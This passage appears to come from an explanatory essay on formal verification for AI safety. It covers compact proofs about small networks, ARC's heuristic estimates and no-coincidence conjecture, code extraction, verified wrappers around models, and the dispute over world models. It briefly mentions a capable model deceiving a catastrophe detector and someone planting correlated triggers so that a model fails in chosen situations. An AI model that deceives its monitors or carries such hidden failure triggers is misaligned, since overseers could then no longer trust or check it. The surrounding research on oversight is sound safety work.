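| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
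| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| One of the shorter proofs | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The trick in the last two rows addresses the same problem that arose in the two-neuron network. Suppose one part of a model contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 63. The sum is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately has to allow for a sum as low as −63. Moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the worst cases removes most of this error.

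These experiments are the best direct evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it. The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force. Among the shorter proofs, those of the same length usually gave better guarantees for models that followed the simple rule more closely. But the shorter proofs also guarantee much less, and for a safety property even a few unexamined inputs may be too many. The cubic proof cannot rule out errors on nearly 800,000 inputs, while a typical model is wrong on about 13,000.

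The accumulation of small, unexplained errors mainly kept Gross and colleagues from doing better. An explanation might leave 100 errors of up to 0.01 each. If they are unrelated, they will usually add up to around 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless someone can show that they don't all point in the same direction. When the researchers simplified several of a model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

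Later work has extended the method without removing this obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which a more detailed explanation of networks that had learned an algebraic operation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. People had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to automate them. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe activations in many layers with one shared list of features. If a layer can magnify differences by a factor of up to K, an error in the description before that layer may be K times as large afterwards, plus any error the layer adds.

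With K = 2, for example, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 in ten layers. The experiments used small models that write children's stories. The method gave meaningful bounds for single layers, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything useful about a whole model.

The connection between proof and explanation has other uses. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should allow a short proof of a tight bound. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses network verifiers to find circuits, small parts of a network that provably account for its behaviour over a whole range of inputs.

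### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes the problem to the difficulty of proving that something has no structure. For example, a proof about a part of a network that detects curves must show that no other part cancels its signal. Researchers normally assume no such part exists until someone finds one.

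ARC wants to make this kind of reasoning precise. A heuristic explanation is based on some known structure and the assumption that everything else is unrelated. ARC calls this the presumption of independence. The conclusion can change when someone points out further structure.

Mathematicians reason about the Collatz loop in a similar way. When n is odd, the loop computes 3·n + 1, which is even, and then halves it until the result is odd. If each halving is as likely to give an even number as an odd one, there are two halvings on average, so n typically shrinks to about three quarters between one odd number and the next. This explains why the sequences keep coming down, although nobody has proved that they always do.

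The same example shows how such reasoning can mislead. If the loop computes 3·n − 1 for odd n instead, the estimate is again three quarters, but starting from 5 the loop produces 14, 7, 20, 10 and then 5 again, so it never ends. The estimate concerns growth and does not rule out cycles, so it does not prove termination.

ARC measures how good an explanation is by counting bits of surprise. One example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs "true" in all 256 cases. Without an explanation, that is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all coming up heads, which is 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, takes 1 bit and reduces the total to about 107. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other takes 23 bits in all and leaves nothing to explain. Here the best explanation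 is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that in general.

ARC also produced a heuristic explanation for the model that finds the largest of four numbers. The explanation's estimates of the model's accuracy were much closer to the truth than the bounds from the proofs. However, an estimate can be too high and lead people to trust the model too much, which a proven lower bound can't do.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

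Heuristic explanations are useful only if surprising behaviour usually has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that when an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so each output comes from exactly one input.

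Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs (2^20) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such inputs. The chance of there being none is about e^(−1024), or 1 in 10^445. A circuit with this property therefore probably has some special structure.

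The conjecture is that there is a fast (polynomial-time) checking algorithm V, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- if P(C) is true, some π whose length is at most polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice serves as an explanation. V resembles a proof checker, except that it may accept some circuits that lack the property. If V were never allowed to do so, the conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP, so every SAT formula with no solution would have a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt this. ARC thinks its conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved in ZFC, because nobody can rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

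A proof of the conjecture would still leave the main safety question open. The second condition limits how often V accepts random circuits. It does not cover trained networks, which are not random, or circuits built to be accepted wrongly. ARC presents the conjecture as a test of its basic belief that network behaviour has explanations, and says it might change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false.

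### Competing with sampling

ARC's current programme has the more practical aim of estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic. Tests are a poor way to measure very rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions are met, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is therefore 10^−18, and random tests would need about 10^18 runs to detect it. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs, and multiply them.

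The programme rests on what ARC calls the matching sampling principle. It conjectures that every network design has an estimation method, and every choice of weights an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves, such that for any tolerance ε the method

1. takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the model;
2. is on average at least as accurate as that many random samples;
3. is "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the structure of the network and doesn't assume that a few tested inputs represent the rest.

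For ε = 0.01 the method could take as long as 10,000 runs. ARC hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling would do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. People don't need to be able to read the explanation, which may be as large and obscure as the network. One algorithm would build the explanation during training, and another would use it to compute the estimate.

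ARC reports that its researchers made good progress in 2025, but on simple cases. They found a method that is competitive with sampling for estimating the overlap of randomly chosen regions of space. For networks with random weights, they had a proof sketch and experiments that supported their method. They also had a partial solution for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. None of this yet applies to a trained transformer, and "mechanistic" still has no formal definition.

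The method also has a problem in principle. If the three conditions in the example have a common cause and always occur together, the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Training might well produce such a link, or someone might introduce one to make the model fail in a chosen situation. ARC responds that an explanation built during training should record where such links come from. But the estimation method relies on the explanation and cannot verify it, so it has no equivalent of the kernel that checks proofs in a proof assistant. ARC also needs a reliable detector of catastrophic outputs, and admits that a clever enough model might deceive one built from other models.

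### Turning the network into code

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose to avoid proofs about networks. They argue that a network is good at learning, but people don't have to run it afterwards. Automated interpretability tools could extract the algorithm it has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which people could then verify and run instead.

In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried the extraction step on small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. They trained the networks on 62 simple algorithmic tasks. Their program, MIPS, tries to describe each network's state with a few whole numbers or bits, then searches for short formulas that update them. It produced correct Python code for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30, and MIPS solved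 13 that GPT-4 did not.

A program that adds two binary numbers digit by digit is an example of such code. Between steps, it only has to remember whether to carry a 1. If a and b are the next digits of the two numbers and c is the carry, the program computes t = a + b + c, outputs the remainder of t divided by 2, and sets the new carry to 1 if t is at least 2 and to 0 otherwise. A loop invariant relates the digits written so far and the carry to the sum of the digits read so far, and a verifier can check it in the usual way.

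Extraction has one great advantage over a compact proof. The extracted code replaces the network, so a proof about the code remains valid even if the code behaves differently from the network. But somebody still has to specify what the code should do, and a programmer could have written the code for these 62 tasks directly. Current language models probably could too, which may be why Tegmark's later plan has them write verified programs.

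*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes replacing one mechanism in GPT-2, a three-connection circuit that handles quotation marks, with a small symbolic program. A solver then proved several properties of the circuit for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The result does not verify the original GPT-2.

This seems unlikely to extend to most of what language models do. A rule for quotation marks is short, but a model's ability to tell a complaint from a joke may have no description much shorter than the model's weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that current explanations of networks are often incomplete and that researchers struggle to summarise computations over many generated tokens. It describes these as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers, but says there is a clear gap between explaining a model and guaranteeing its safety.

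### Putting a verified program around the model

The other way to avoid a proof about the network is to check everything it produces, as Blum and Kannan proposed for ordinary programs. A division program could ask a model for the answer:

```
(q, r) := the model's answer for x and y
if x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y then return (q, r)
else return the result of repeated subtraction
```

For x ≥ 0 and y > 0, this program is correct whatever numbers the model returns, and a bad model can only make it slower. The proof assumes that the model always returns a number in time and has no other way to affect the program, so the surrounding system must enforce a time limit and prevent the model from changing x and y.

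Engineers have used the same arrangement for machines. In Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, a complex, unverified controller runs a machine as long as the machine stays well within a safe region. If the machine comes too close to the edge, a simple, verified controller takes over. This works only if the switch happens early enough, and proving that it does requires equations for how the machine moves.

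Division is easy to check because its specification is a short formula. A checker can also confirm that an email goes only to addresses on an approved list, or that a dose of medicine is below a limit. It can't confirm whether the email misleads its reader, because no formula defines that.

A second, smaller network can act as the checker when no formula is available. One benchmark in the verification competition consists of two such filters, each with about 4,000 weights. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other medical questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the filter takes as input. For each example sentence, the verifier had to prove that the filter also recognises everything in a region around several rewordings. Two tools decided all 1,080 cases, but the property was true in only 418. No proof covers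 the conversion from sentences to numbers, so a new rewording may fall outside the verified region.

### Whether proofs can reach the world

Many of the harms people fear from AI happen outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to these harms with a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

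Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody has the world models this would require. His argument can be put in four steps:

1. A proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the world needs an accurate symbolic model of the relevant part of it.
2. The most serious threats involve living things and human societies, for which no complete set of rules exists.
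3. Even with complete rules, a prover would need precise data about the starting conditions, which nobody can collect on that scale.
4. Strong guarantees against these threats are therefore not a realistic prospect in the near future.

The first step is Fetzer's point about physical machines, but the second goes further. Engineers can test a model of a chip against millions of identical chips, but no one has a comparable way to test a model of a new virus's effect on a population. A verifier could prove that a machine that makes DNA to order never makes a sequence on a list of known dangers. To prove that it never makes anything harmful, someone would first have to write a formula that defines which possible sequences are harmful.

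Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic who helps maintain the testing tool Hypothesis, has similarly objected that a proof inherits every omission in its model of the world, and that attackers look for these omissions. For example, attackers could change bits in a memory chip by rapidly reading neighbouring ones, an effect that was missing from the models programmers relied on.

Omohundro replies that the basic laws of physics are known precisely enough for everything engineers build, and that a guarantee doesn't require an exact prediction. Bridge builders use cautious limits on the strength of steel and choose designs that are easy to analyse, rather than calculating where every atom will go. He and Tegmark suggest that people could similarly design chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules. These rules can be about the program and the chip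 alone, so stating them doesn't require a model of society.

Other defenders of the approach add that a world model can give a range of possible outcomes where the science is incomplete, and a proof can then show that the probability of harm is below some limit. Dalrymple's research programme at the British funding agency ARIA started with areas where good models exist, such as electricity grids.

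The verification competition includes two problems of that sort. In one, networks with up to 680,000 weights predict how to run a power grid, and the verifier must show that the plan never exceeds the grid's physical limits by more than a tolerance. α,β-CROWN decided 68 of 69 cases, although the benchmark's designers admit that the changes in demand they consider do not exactly match physical laws. The other problem concerns the stability of a flying drone. α,β-CROWN decided all 80 cases, but the drone in the proof is a small network trained to imitate the equations of motion. These are real theorems about control systems, but each depends on an approximation that the proof does not check.

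Dickson's objection is therefore strongest against the guarantees he targets, those about disease or human behaviour, while the replies to it are most convincing for machines designed to be predictable. Allowing for uncertainty narrows the disagreement less than it seems to. Suppose a proof shows that the risk of a disaster is at most one in a million according to the world model, but there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important. The actual risk could then be as high as about 5%, and further work on the proof would not reduce it.
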